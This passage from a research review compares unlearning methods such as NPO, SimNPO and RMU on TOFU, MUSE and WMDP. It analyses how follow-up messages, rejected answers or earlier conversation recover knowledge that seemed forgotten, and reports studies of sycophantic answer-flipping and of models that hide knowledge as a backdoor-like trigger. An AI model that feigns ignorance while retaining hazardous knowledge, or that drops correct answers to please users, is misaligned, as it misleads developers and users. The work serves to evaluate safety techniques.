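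The fading weight slows NPO but doesn't stop it. On the logistic classifier, GA's distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of updates. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO's distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. Increasing the number of updates from 100 to 10,000 moves GA about 100 times as far from the starting weights, but NPO only about twice as far.

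The same pattern appeared in a small simulation with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to retain. Within 1,200 updates, every method except refusal training came very close to a retrained model on the forget examples. After that, GA kept drifting away from the retrained model on the retained examples, even with a retain term. NPO and DPO, each with a retain term, drifted slowly and then levelled off.

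Wang and colleagues, who measured how each GA update harms other data, found that NPO's weight, besides stopping unlearning early, tends to favour forget examples whose updates do little damage elsewhere. This protects the model, but those examples also tend to contribute less to forgetting. In some cases the weight was wrongly small for an example that would have helped forgetting a lot with almost no harm to other data. Their variant, TNPO, computes the weight for each token instead of each answer, and its harm to other data was close to zero at each step.

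### SimNPO: dropping the copy of the original model

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proposes SimNPO on the grounds that NPO wrongly measures progress by distance from the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Three of the four people who proposed NPO also worked on this paper, so it is partly a correction of their own method.

Fan and colleagues object that NPO gives too little weight to the answers the model had memorized best. Suppose two answers now have a log-probability of −60, but one started at −5 because the model had memorized it, while the other started at −40. At $\beta=0.1$, NPO gives the first a weight of 0.008 and the second 0.24. It isn't obvious that the first should get more, since both answers are now equally unlikely, but their measurements support the objection. When they split TOFU's 10-author forget set by how strongly the model had memorized each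 answer, NPO's forget quality was close to zero on the strongly memorized part. The problem was milder when they split the set by length, with a forget quality of 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half.

Their other objection is that the weight has little effect at first. During the first pass over the data, most of NPO's weights were near 1, as the calculation above suggests, so the early updates resembled GA and utility dropped sharply.

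Simply deleting $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the weight would turn it into a constant and NPO back into GA. SimNPO instead replaces the comparison with the answer's own log-probability, divided by its length $|y|$ in tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

The margin $\gamma$ demands extra suppression. Fan and colleagues normally set it to zero because a larger margin can damage the model faster. With $\gamma=0$, the weight on GA's gradient becomes

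$$w'=\frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2\,\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}},\qquad \bar p=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

where $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With $\beta=1$ and $\bar p=0.9$, a 10-token answer gets a weight of 0.095 and a 40-token answer 0.024. When $\bar p$ has fallen to 0.1, the weights are 0.018 and 0.005. Short answers get a stronger push per token, and the push fades with the answer's actual probability, wherever it started.

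This solves the first problem more clearly than the second. For a well-memorized answer, $\bar p$ is near 1, so the fraction on the right is also near 1. Early in training, SimNPO's weights therefore differ mainly by answer length. In Fan and colleagues' plots, SimNPO indeed gave short answers more weight during the first two passes, and its weights later evened out.

They also tested the idea on artificial data, where they could control length and memorization. They trained a small GPT-2 model on random walks among three groups of states, with walks among states 1 to 3 to be retained and walks among 4 to 6 and among 7 to 9 to be forgotten. When the walks among 7 to 9 had 5 steps and the rest had 20, NPO damaged the retained walks more than SimNPO did for the same degree of forgetting on the short walks. When all the walks had 20 steps but the model had never trained on one of the two forget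 groups, NPO again treated those two groups more unevenly than SimNPO did.

SimNPO has a practical advantage too, since training no longer needs a second copy of the model in memory or its stored predictions.

### Teaching the model something else to say

NPO and SimNPO lower the probability of an answer without specifying what replaces it. Refusal training is ordinary training on the forget questions with "I don't know" or a similar phrase as the answer. It specifies a replacement, but its loss contains no term for the old answer.

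When asked about Benedikt Oyarzun's father, the model learns to begin with "I" where it used to begin with "Benedikt". Because the probabilities for the first token must add up to 1, "Benedikt" becomes less likely. But training never covers the position after "Benedikt Oyarzun's father worked as a", so nothing in the loss directly makes "ferry" less likely there. The probability of "ferry" may still fall because all positions share the same weights, but it may not.

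Experiments suggest that this kind of replacement training mostly doesn't remove the old answers. Wang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B with TOFU and measured how much of the forgotten text the model still stored. The score was between 0.77 and 0.83 before unlearning, depending on the forget set, and about 0.84 afterwards for all three sets. The score for reworded text also rose, for example from 0.31 to 0.43 on the largest set. Their step-by-step measurements showed that early training removed some of the text, but further training strengthened the old answers again.

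Fan and colleagues also report that a refusal-trained model retained information missing from its replies. The replies shared almost no words with the true answers (a ROUGE score of 0.02), yet the model assigned those answers a probability of 0.60. The table's headings must be wrong to describe the unlearned models' figures as one minus the score, because the collapsed GA model would then reproduce every answer perfectly.

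Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with refusals, with or without DPO, also tended to answer "I don't know" to common-sense questions. Refusing also doesn't match the behavior of the retrained reference model, which would probably guess.

AltPO teaches the model to guess. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) traces NPO's nonsensical outputs to its lack of positive feedback on the forget questions. AltPO restores the preferred half of DPO but fills it with plausible false answers to the same question:

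$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AltPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{y_a}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_a,y_f\mid x_f)\right]+w_r\,\text{NLL}(y_r\mid x_r)$$

Here $y_f$ is the answer to forget and $y_a$ is an alternative. The last term is the usual prediction loss, negative log-likelihood (NLL), on retained pairs, and $w_r$ sets its strength. For Oyarzun's father, the alternatives might be a clockmaker, a schoolteacher and a carpenter. Training on only one would make the model repeat a single falsehood with confidence, replacing a privacy problem with misinformation. AltPO therefore samples several alternatives per question and trains on all of them, which should leave the model unsure, much like the retrained reference.

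Unlike refusal training, AltPO keeps the rejected half of the preference pair and explicitly lowers the probability of the old answer. But it uses DPO's gradient weight, which shrinks once the alternative answer is likely enough, no matter how likely the old answer still is.

It is unclear how much NPO needs such guidance. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama models with NPO on TOFU's 10-author set for 70 updates. They took the final model's answers to held-out questions and checked, every ten updates, whether the next NPO step would make those answers more likely. It did at every check, so NPO consistently moved the model towards a stable set of answers, even though it was given no target answers. But because the test uses whatever the final model writes as the target, a model that moved consistently towards poor answers would also pass.

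### Scores on single questions

In the 2024 experiment that made NPO a standard baseline, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget TOFU authors, using ten passes over the forget set and five random seeds. They compared NPO with GA, refusal training and DPO, and combined each with a retain term. For GA, NPO and DPO, they also tried the KL penalty on retained text.

With 2 authors to forget, GA reached its best forget quality at the sixth update and then fell sharply. With 10 and 20 authors, its forget quality never reached the 0.05 threshold and later dropped to a tiny fraction of it. NPO's forget quality rose over several passes and then stayed level. With 10 authors, only the NPO variants exceeded 0.05. With 20 authors, only NPO with a retain term did so while preserving most of the model's utility.

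The comparison uses each method at the point in training where its forget quality was highest. Finding that point requires the retrained reference, which a real developer would not have. Choosing the best point probably helps GA more than NPO, because NPO's forget quality plateaus and so depends little on when training stops.

The retain term protected the rest of the model and also improved forgetting. When Zhang and colleagues raised its weight from 0 to 2 on the 20-author set, forget quality rose, but it fell at a weight of 5. They suggest that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular fact. The resulting model might write that Oyarzun's father worked as a baker, roughly as the retrained reference would. GA models and NPO models without a retain term more often lose the form along with the fact.

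On tasks larger than TOFU's standard ones, with 40 and 60 authors to forget, only NPO with a retain term had a forget quality above 0.05. With 100 authors, its forget quality was about 0.001 when the forget and retain terms had equal weights, but rose above 0.05 when the retain term had a weight of 5. With 180 of the 200 authors to forget, a weight of 12 also brought it above 0.05. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases. Forget quality was measured on the standard 20 authors in all of these runs, so the results cover only a sample of what the model had to forget.

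Fan and colleagues later ran the 10-author task on the same model and added SimNPO. The last column below is the ROUGE score on the fictitious authors the model was supposed to remember.

| Method | Forget quality | Utility | ROUGE on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| GA | 0.000000002 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GradDiff | 0.000000004 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Refusal training | 0.000000002 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
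| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The preference-based methods do much better on TOFU's main measure. GradDiff, NPO and refusal training have nearly the same utility, so NPO's advantage over the other two is that it more closely resembles the retrained reference on the forgotten authors. But the last column shows that NPO and SimNPO roughly halved the model's score on the other fictitious authors. The utility figure hides much of this drop because the scores on real authors and world facts held up. Fan and colleagues also noticed that the NPO model sometimes repeated itself when answering questions about the forgotten authors, while SimNPO's replies looked more like the retrained model's.

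On MUSE's news articles, NPO suppressed the text much more than its content. Its score for continuing articles word for word fell from 58 to 3, well under the retrained model's 21. Its score on questions about the same articles fell only from 63 to 57, against 33 for the retrained model. SimNPO lowered the question score to 45 and GradDiff lowered it to 31, but GradDiff scored 28 on the material to retain, compared with 38 for NPO and 40 for SimNPO. A model can evidently stop reproducing an article's wording and still answer questions about it, so follow-up queries that ask for a fact in different words may still recover that fact.

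Wang and colleagues report results that make NPO's lead less clear. They added a KL penalty to every method and trained for five passes instead of ten, with $\beta=0.5$ for NPO. The table gives their figures for Llama-2-7B after forgetting 20 authors.

| Method | Utility | Forgotten text still stored | Retained text still stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| GA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
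| Replacement answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| NPO | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| TNPO | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| WGA | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| RMU | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

NPO kept the model usable where GA destroyed it, but it erased the retained text about as thoroughly as the forgotten text. WGA, which is gradient ascent with a fading weight, beat NPO in every column. NPO's advantage over plain GA therefore comes mainly from the fading weight, which gradient-based methods can also use. NPO applies its weight to a whole answer and TNPO applies it to each token, and the gap between them is larger than most gaps between gradient-based and preference-based methods.

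In these runs, Wang and colleagues also found a forget quality far below 0.05 for NPO on 10 authors, whereas Fan and colleagues reported 0.79. The two teams used different retain terms, numbers of passes and tuning procedures, any of which might explain the gap. A ranking on TOFU seems to hold for a particular training setup more than for a method in general.

RMU, the comparator that scrambles internal activations, may be closer to preference-based methods than its loss suggests. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) use a Taylor approximation to show that small random noise in the activations of forget-set text raises the loss on that text. They conclude that preference-based methods and RMU amount to the same thing. But the derivation shows only that scrambling activations makes the answer less likely, not that making the answer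 less likely has to scramble the activations. They also claim, more broadly, that both kinds of training teach the model to react to words from the forget set as it would to a planted trigger, and so hide knowledge instead of erasing it.

### Bringing back what the model knew before

TOFU tests whether a model has lost information, while *RESTOR* (Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether the model returns to what it knew before the unwanted data arrived. If someone trains a model on false claims about Nelson Mandela and then removes them, the model should again say that he was born in South Africa. A model that names a third country has forgotten the false claim but does not match a model never trained on it.

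They started with Llama-3 8B and 1,051 facts about 50 famous people. They had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false versions of these facts, with each false fact appearing about 60 times, and trained the model on them. Accuracy fell from 66% to between 44% and 61%. It fell further when the passages also contained true but unrelated facts, apparently because the longer and more varied text taught the falsehoods better. They then unlearned the passages with GA, with NPO and with a method that maximizes the KL divergence from the corrupted model on those passages, unlike the KL penalty above, which keeps a model close to the original. No method had access to the correct facts.

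On the most heavily corrupted model, which had an accuracy of 44%, NPO raised accuracy to 64%, GA lowered it to 38%, and the KL method left it at 45%. NPO came within three or four percentage points of the original model at every level of corruption. On a slightly less corrupted model, Rezaei and colleagues sorted the facts that the false passages had overwritten by what happened to them during unlearning:

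| Answer after unlearning | NPO | KL method | GA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original true answer | 73% | 39% | 21% |
| A new wrong answer | 20% | 50% | 66% |
| The same false answer as before | 6% | 11% | 12% |

GA also destroyed 32% of the facts that had survived the corruption, while NPO destroyed 4%. Both methods lowered the token probabilities of the false answers, but NPO returned that probability to the true answers, while GA spread it over other plausible ones. According to Rezaei and colleagues, this difference had gone unnoticed because the two kinds of method had scored about equally well on earlier benchmarks, both at forgetting and at preserving the rest of the model.

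NPO is the only preference-based method in the experiment. *RESTOR* applies it to each token separately, as TNPO does, so the result may be due as much to that choice as to preference optimization. The corruption and the unlearning also changed the same small set of added weights (adapters), leaving the original weights fixed. This makes the earlier state easier to recover than it would be after ordinary training.

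The result supports NPO more than it supports training on replacement answers. The corruption step in this experiment closely resembles the training in refusal methods and the preferred half of AltPO, where the model learns to give a different answer in place of the true one. Sixty repetitions of a falsehood changed the model's answers, but further training brought back 73% of the overwritten facts without showing the model the truth. Rezaei and colleagues found that facts the model had originally been confident about were the most likely to return. The overwritten facts that returned had remained in the model, although a user can't do the training needed to recover them from a chat window.

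## Does the answer come back when the user says it is wrong or asks for a second look?

Pan and Wang tested what happens when a user objects to a chat model's answer. They used two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, and two WMDP topics, biosecurity (WMDP-Bio) and cybersecurity (WMDP-Cyber). For each topic, they trained six versions of each model to forget it, using GA or NPO either alone, with ordinary training on retained text (GD), or with the KL penalty. GA combined with GD is GradDiff. The retained text came from Wikidata, a public database of general facts, and they chose the learning rates and other parameters by grid search. For comparison, they added RMU models that other teams had trained and published.

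Each test has two rounds. In round one, the model gets a question with four options, and the experimenter records the letter with the highest logit as its answer. Because the model doesn't write anything, this works even for a model that would produce gibberish in a chat. Round two has three versions.

- **Told it is wrong.** The user's message says that the chosen letter is wrong and asks for the right one. The model may pick any of the four letters, including the same one again.
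- **First choice barred.** The message is the same, but the experimenter removes the first letter from the candidates, so the model has to pick one of the other three.
- **Asked to reconsider.** The user asks the model to think again and give its best answer, without hinting whether the first one was right.

The "wrong" message follows only questions the model missed, and a question counts as correct if either the first or second answer is correct. The request to reconsider follows every question, so in that test the model can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

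The table gives the cybersecurity results as percentages. The fifth column covers only the questions the model missed in round one.

| Model | First answer | Told it is wrong | First choice barred | Barred, missed questions only | Asked to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 40.7 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Llama, GA | 24.8 | 30.9 | 64.2 | 52.4 | 27.6 |
| Llama, GA+GD | 24.8 | 31.0 | 64.4 | 52.7 | 27.7 |
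| Llama, GA+KL | 25.2 | 33.8 | 62.9 | 50.3 | 28.0 |
| Llama, NPO | 26.9 | 56.3 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 33.3 |
| Llama, NPO+GD | 26.9 | 55.5 | 55.9 | 39.7 | 33.8 |
| Llama, NPO+KL | 26.9 | 57.4 | 57.8 | 42.3 | 34.3 |
| Llama, RMU | 28.2 | 34.6 | 53.0 | 34.6 | 28.3 |
| Zephyr, original | 44.0 | 63.3 | 64.2 | 36.1 | 37.0 |
| Zephyr, GA | 26.6 | 52.9 | 57.1 | 41.5 | 26.7 |
| Zephyr, GA+GD | 26.6 | 56.3 | 59.3 | 44.6 | 27.1 |
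| Zephyr, GA+KL | 26.6 | 56.3 | 59.3 | 44.6 | 27.1 |
| Zephyr, NPO | 26.6 | 51.4 | 56.0 | 40.0 | 27.5 |
| Zephyr, NPO+GD | 26.6 | 53.8 | 56.2 | 40.4 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr, NPO+KL | 26.8 | 56.8 | 57.3 | 41.7 | 29.2 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 31.1 | 41.1 | 53.9 | 33.1 | 31.4 |

Pan and Wang conclude that users can often recover knowledge that seemed forgotten when tested with a single question. The data support this, but less strongly than the raw scores suggest.

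### How much of the rise is luck

Scores are highest when a wrong first choice is ruled out and the model answers again. On WMDP-Bio, Llama-GA reached 75.65% and Llama-NPO 70.15% this way, although both get only about 25% right on single questions. Guessing alone would score 50%, because a model that knows nothing gets 25 of 100 questions right on the first try and another 25 by guessing among the three remaining options on the other 75. Luck therefore accounts for roughly half the rise in both models, and the other half needs another explanation.

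On the questions a model missed in the first round, chance accuracy in the second is one in three. On cybersecurity, the RMU models score close to chance, at 34.6% for Llama and 33.1% for Zephyr, while all 12 GA and NPO models in the table score above it, from 39.7% to 52.7%. For biosecurity, accuracy on the missed questions can be estimated from the overall scores. If first-round accuracy was about 25%, Llama-GA got about 67% of its missed questions right and Llama-NPO about 60%. The original Llama gets 67% when asked once with all four options.

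The original model's expected score with one wrong option removed gives a rough yardstick for the unlearned models. On cybersecurity, the original Llama ranks the right option first on 40.7% of questions and second on another 24.6%. Removing one of the three wrong options at random would eliminate its first choice in a third of those second-place cases, adding 8.2 points for an expected score of 48.9%. Llama-GA scored 52.4% on the questions it had missed, so by this yardstick GA removed none of the model's cybersecurity knowledge that a multiple-choice test can detect. Llama-NPO scored 41.2%, about halfway between guessing and the original model's expected score. The original Zephyr's expected score is 50.8%, and both methods fall about halfway or a little below, with GA at 41.5% and NPO at 40.0%.

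The calculation assumes that the unlearned model's first choice is unrelated to the information it retains. First-round scores near 25% make that plausible but don't prove it.

### A wrong answer that the model keeps

When the user says the answer is wrong but the model may repeat it, there is no single chance level. It depends on how often the model switches. If $A_1$ is the percentage right in round one and $s$ is the share of wrong answers that the model changes, then switching at random would give

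$$A_{\text{chance}}=A_1+(100-A_1)\,\frac{s}{3}.$$

A model that never switches stays at 25, and one that always switches gets 50. Pan and Wang report $s$ for every model, so we can calculate chance for each and how many of the changed answers were right.

| Model (cybersecurity) | Wrong answers changed | Chance at that rate | Actual score | Changed answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GA | 9% | 27.0 | 30.9 | 93% |
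| Llama, NPO | 97% | 50.6 | 56.3 | 41% |
| Llama, RMU | 25% | 34.1 | 34.6 | 36% |
| Zephyr, GA | 82% | 46.7 | 52.9 | 44% |
| Zephyr, NPO | 80% | 46.1 | 51.4 | 42% |
| Zephyr, RMU | 42% | 40.6 | 41.1 | 35% |

Llama-GA is the exception. It kept 91% of its wrong answers after the user called them wrong, which is why its score of 30.9% looks so safe. But when it did switch, it was nearly always right, whereas random switching would be right a third of the time.

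A preference for one letter would produce this pattern. Suppose a multiple-choice question about Benedikt Oyarzun's father offers clockmaker (A), schoolteacher (B), ferry mechanic (C) and carpenter (D). The model still slightly favours the correct answer, so C scores 1 and the others 0. But unlearning has also trained it to prefer the letter B, whatever B says, which adds 5 points to B, so the model answers B. The user's objection lowers B's score to 3, and the model answers B again. If the experimenter bars B, the model answers C. With a smaller preference for B, the objection alone would have changed the answer to C. Where the model has more knowledge, C may also overtake B without the bar, so the few answers that change tend to be correct.

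*Unlearners Can Lie* provides separate evidence for such preferences. The experimenters added a fifth option, "I don't know", to WMDP-Bio questions and always placed it at E. An NPO model chose E on 71.0% of the questions, and on 71.1% when they replaced the text of E with an irrelevant sentence. In another test, they shuffled the positions, and the model chose "I don't know" 19% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random guessing. The model had been choosing the letter rather than admitting ignorance. GA is therefore not the only method that produces such a preference.

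A model is usually called rigid when it doesn't change an answer after the user gives it reason to. Rigidity keeps Llama-GA from revealing the erased answer when a user says "wrong", but the knowledge is still available to anyone who can get past the first letter. All of these GA and NPO models also lost much of their general knowledge, at least as measured by MMLU, so a model that doesn't change its answer may simply be broken.

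### A request to reconsider

The request to reconsider gives the cleanest evidence because it contains no information about the answer. The user doesn't say the first choice was wrong or remove an option, so a model that guesses again still has a 25% chance of being right.

On cybersecurity, Llama-NPO's accuracy rose from 26.9% to 33.3% although it changed only 9.1% of its answers, so at least 70% of the changes must have gone from wrong to right. Llama-GA gained 2.9 points by changing 3.0% of its answers, nearly all from wrong to right. The original Llama changed 43% of its answers but gained only 0.3 points, presumably because its first answers already reflected most of its knowledge.

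The gains are much smaller on Zephyr: 0.1 points for GA alone, 1.0 for NPO alone, and 2.4 for NPO with the KL penalty. The original Zephyr fell from 44% to 37% because it switched away from many correct answers. An ordinary second look therefore recovers some forgotten knowledge, but the amount depends heavily on the model and is about seven points in the worst cybersecurity case.

### GA against NPO, pair by pair

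The experiment allows 12 matched comparisons between the two families, across two models, two topics and three settings (alone, with GD and with KL). The counts in the table below come from simple arithmetic on Pan and Wang's tables; the paper does not report them.

| What happens in round two | Which family gives more right answers |
|---|---|
| First choice barred (missed questions only) | GA in all 12 pairs, by about 1.5 to 13 points |
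| Asked to reconsider | NPO in 11 of 12 pairs |
| Told it is wrong, free to repeat | Mixed |

Fewer right answers mean better hiding. By this measure, NPO does better when the experimenter bars the model's first choice, and GA does better when the user only asks for a second look. A plausible reason is that GA leaves more knowledge in the model but makes it less likely to change its first answer, which helps only when the model can keep that answer. On cybersecurity, the GA model changed fewer answers than its NPO counterpart in all six pairs when asked to reconsider.

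The mixed result for "wrong" fits the same explanation. On cybersecurity, NPO's rate of right answers was 24 to 25 points higher than GA's in all three Llama pairs, mostly because the GA models did not switch answers. On Zephyr, where both families switch readily, the gaps ranged from 2.6 points higher for GA to 0.5 points higher for NPO. After allowing for differences in switching, GA alone scored 3.9 points above chance and NPO alone 5.7.

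NPO came out ahead in all twelve pairs, but this is weaker evidence than twelve independent results because adding GD or KL to GA made little difference. On Zephyr, GA+GD and GA+KL have identical scores to two decimals in most columns, so counting them separately almost counts one result twice. Two models and two topics give closer to four independent comparisons. If the families were equal, NPO would come out ahead in all four by chance one time in 16.

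Some of the gaps are also small. The cybersecurity scores are multiples of 0.05 points, which implies about 2,000 questions, and each unlearned model missed nearly 1,500 of them. The sampling error on the difference between two such scores is nearly 2 points, more than the smallest gap of 1.5. The Llama gaps of 8 to 13 points are much larger than this error, but they come from one trained model per setting, and a different learning rate or random seed might change them.

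So NPO probably removes or disrupts more of what a multiple-choice question can detect, at least in Llama. But the results for the reconsider message suggest that it hides the information less well from a user who says "are you sure?"

### Would a real user send these messages?

Telling the model that it is wrong assumes the user knows its answer is wrong. Often that user already knows the right answer, so the model has nothing left to leak to them. But some users can recognise a wrong answer without knowing the right one. For example, a hacker can try a command and see it fail, and someone who knows that Oyarzun's father never taught can reject "schoolteacher" without knowing about the ferries.

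A user with no idea of the answer could also reject every first reply and keep the second. The table shows how well this would work if the model could not repeat its first choice. Llama-GA's second answer would be right on 39.5% of all cybersecurity questions (its final score of 64.2 minus the 24.8 it had right at first), nearly matching the 40.7% that the original Llama gets when asked once. Llama-NPO's second answer would be right on 30.1%, against 25% for guessing. The difference between the two families therefore matters a good deal for this user.

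Users without access to a model's internals can't bar its first choice, but they can ask the question again with only the other three options. Barring the first choice is therefore less artificial than it looks, though Pan and Wang didn't test the shortened question, and the new wording might change the result.

The multiple-choice format is a bigger departure from ordinary use. The correct answer is among the options, and the model may be able to pick it out even if it could no longer write it. Forcing the model to choose a letter also hides failures that would make a conversation impossible. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, for example, published NPO and GradDiff versions of Zephyr followed instructions on 0% of a set of common-sense questions. Pan and Wang list the multiple-choice format among their study's limitations, along with the prompt wording and the testing of only two mid-sized models.

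The request to reconsider is the closest of the three messages to what an ordinary user would write, because people often ask chatbots to double-check answers, whether or not they suspect a mistake.

### What the same messages do to ordinary models

Models that haven't undergone unlearning also change their answers under pressure. Researchers call this habit of agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy sycophancy. *Are You Sure?* (2023) found that several chatbots often flipped their answers and became less accurate when challenged on classification tasks. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) found that models from the Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen series were more likely to abandon a correct answer than to fix an incorrect one. *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) reports accuracy drops of up to 47% in long conversations with a persistent user.

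More recent work separates the user's objection from any answer the user supplies. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked ordinary models trivia questions that they had to answer in their own words, then sent different follow-ups to the same first answer. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions:

| Follow-up | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
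| "Please answer again" | 0 | 5 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 12 | 71 |
| The correct answer, without calling the model wrong | 57 | 10 |
| A false answer, without calling the model wrong | 1 | 77 |

Telling the model it was wrong, without giving the correct answer, halved its accuracy from about 60% to 30%. The model corrected 12 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 71 of its 119 right answers to wrong ones, which looks more like added randomness than an attempt to find the right answer. When given the correct answer, it corrected 57 of the wrong ones, mostly by copying what it was given.

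Asking again was just as ineffective on models related to those Pan and Wang used. It corrected 8 of 200 answers on Llama-3-8B and 2 on Mistral-7B, the family on which Zephyr is built. Challenging the model and stating the correct answer corrected 48 and 49, respectively. Tran also tried 27 everyday rewordings of the follow-ups. On average, 2.6% of answers went from wrong to right when the user named no answer, compared with 27.5% when the user named the correct one.

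Errors that remained after one request to answer again were especially hard to correct. On Qwen2.5-7B, repeating the request up to the tenth turn corrected 3 of 81 such errors, and asking the question in a fresh chat corrected none. In two follow-up studies with success criteria fixed in advance, no message without an answer in it corrected 15% or more of these errors on any of four models under the main scoring rule. One such message came close on Llama and reached exactly 15% under a different scoring method.

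Ordinary models rarely correct a wrong answer just because a user asks again, and a model that never learned a fact has nothing to recover. Llama-NPO gained 6.3 points after a request to reconsider, while the original Llama gained almost nothing from the same message. Llama-NPO's gain is therefore unlikely to be a general effect of asking twice, which makes the evidence of recovery in unlearned models more convincing.

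Pan and Wang's scores for "wrong" don't measure what a user would get, because the objection is made only on missed questions, so right answers can't become wrong. Tran's 71 broken answers suggest that a user who objected to everything would lose many of the answers that were right at first.

The baseline repair rate also depends on the question format. Qwen2.5-7B repaired 15% of its errors on open questions after being told it was wrong. The original Llama repaired 41% of its errors on the four-option cybersecurity questions, where ruling out the rejected option leaves a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. A 40% repair rate after unlearning would therefore be strong evidence of hidden knowledge on open questions but weak evidence on multiple-choice ones.

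### The nearest thing to a replication

There seems to be no published replication of Pan and Wang's experiment. *Unlearners Can Lie* comes closest, since it also uses Zephyr and WMDP-Bio and asks the model for a second look, but it measures whether the model sticks to a refusal rather than whether the forgotten answer returns.

In the two-turn test, the model first answers an open question. If it refuses or says it doesn't know, the user asks whether it is really sure and demands a yes or no. A "yes" or another refusal counts as consistent. Because the follow-up doesn't let the model state the forgotten fact, a "no" shows only that it has given up its refusal. It may have remembered the answer, or it may just be agreeing with a doubtful user.

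The test provides almost no evidence about GA and NPO, because those models hardly ever refuse. NPO and GradDiff each refused 0.21% of the questions and SimNPO refused none, which leaves few refusals to challenge. (The table names the model as Llama-3-8B, while the text names Qwen3-8B.) In the study's multiple-choice version, the model is told what "someone" chose and is asked what it believes is correct. This version measures agreement with the first choice, not accuracy, and the study reports no figures from it for NPO, SimNPO or GradDiff.

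The test is more informative for methods that train a model to refuse, as DPO often does. Refusal training on top of RMU made Zephyr refuse 63% of the questions, but it still refused only 26% after the user asked if it was sure. The refusals were fragile even though RMU had reduced accuracy on the forgotten topic to close to chance. Even the paper's own, more stable method fell from 64% refusals to 25% over five rounds of follow-up questions. Such a drop is a poor sign for a developer who promised that the model would refuse, but it doesn't prove that the model still holds the information.

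*Decouple to Forget* (2026) spread the sensitive details of 80 TOFU questions over several turns. The share of knowledge forgotten under its own unlearning method was 0.95, compared with 0.96 for single questions. The users in those conversations never call an answer wrong or ask for a second look, so the result doesn't contradict Pan and Wang's. A second look can also be a safeguard, as in *Robust LLM Unlearning via Post Judgment and Multi-round Thinking*, which makes the model check its low-confidence replies before giving them to the user.

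The most useful next experiment would be to send Pan and Wang's three messages to models that have unlearned TOFU authors, using open questions instead of four-option multiple choice. Running the same test on TOFU's retrained reference model would show how much of the apparent recovery is luck.

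## Does earlier conversation bring the answer back?

A user can also influence a chatbot's answer before asking the question. Pan and Wang tested this on GA, NPO and RMU models like those in their correction experiment. A simple program played the user and asked five questions one at a time, confirming each right answer and supplying the correct one after each mistake. It then asked a WMDP test question, and only that answer counted.

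The five earlier questions were either about the forgotten topic or about sociology. They either listed four options or asked the model to answer in its own words. The open questions were the same ones without the options, so only the format differed. The test question always had four options and the user ruled none of them out, so the chance level stays at 25%.

The table gives the biosecurity results as percentages.

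| Model | No history | Sociology, open | Sociology, four options | Biosecurity, open | Biosecurity, four options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 67.32 | 70.54 | 68.97 | 73.13 | 73.92 |
| Llama, GA | 25.06 | 25.77 | 25.45 | 26.16 | 25.53 |
| Llama, GA+GD | 26.47 | 30.32 | 30.79 | 31.03 | 30.95 |
| Llama, GA+KL | 26.47 | 30.56 | 31.19 | 31.11 | 31.03 |
| Llama, NPO | 25.29 | 29.38 | 31.81 | 31.03 | 31.26 |
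| Llama, NPO+GD | 26.39 | 30.01 | 31.66 | 30.48 | 30.32 |
| Llama, NPO+KL | 25.77 | 30.64 | 33.39 | 32.36 | 32.99 |
| Llama, RMU | 27.18 | 27.97 | 28.59 | 24.67 | 24.67 |
| Zephyr, original | 62.45 | 62.29 | 63.71 | 65.99 | 66.22 |
| Zephyr, GA | 25.14 | 25.53 | 31.34 | 24.67 | 33.62 |
| Zephyr, GA+GD | 25.45 | 26.55 | 30.95 | 28.59 | 32.91 |
| Zephyr, GA+KL | 25.06 | 25.61 | 31.34 | 24.67 | 33.62 |
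| Zephyr, NPO | 24.67 | 24.67 | 24.59 | 24.74 | 24.98 |
| Zephyr, NPO+GD | 24.90 | 24.67 | 27.02 | 24.67 | 33.54 |
| Zephyr, NPO+KL | 24.98 | 24.67 | 26.08 | 24.82 | 35.04 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 30.95 | 30.01 | 29.93 | 26.47 | 25.29 |

After five multiple-choice biosecurity questions, Llama-NPO's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 25.29% to 31.26% and Zephyr-GA's from 25.14% to 33.62%. Llama-GA (25.06% to 25.53%) and Zephyr-NPO (24.67% to 24.98%) barely changed. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning through refusal rules, so Llama-NPO gained 76 right answers and Zephyr-GA 108, while Llama-GA gained six and Zephyr-NPO four. The sampling error on the difference between two such scores is at most about 1.7 points, so the two small gains could easily be chance, but the two large ones are unlikely to be.

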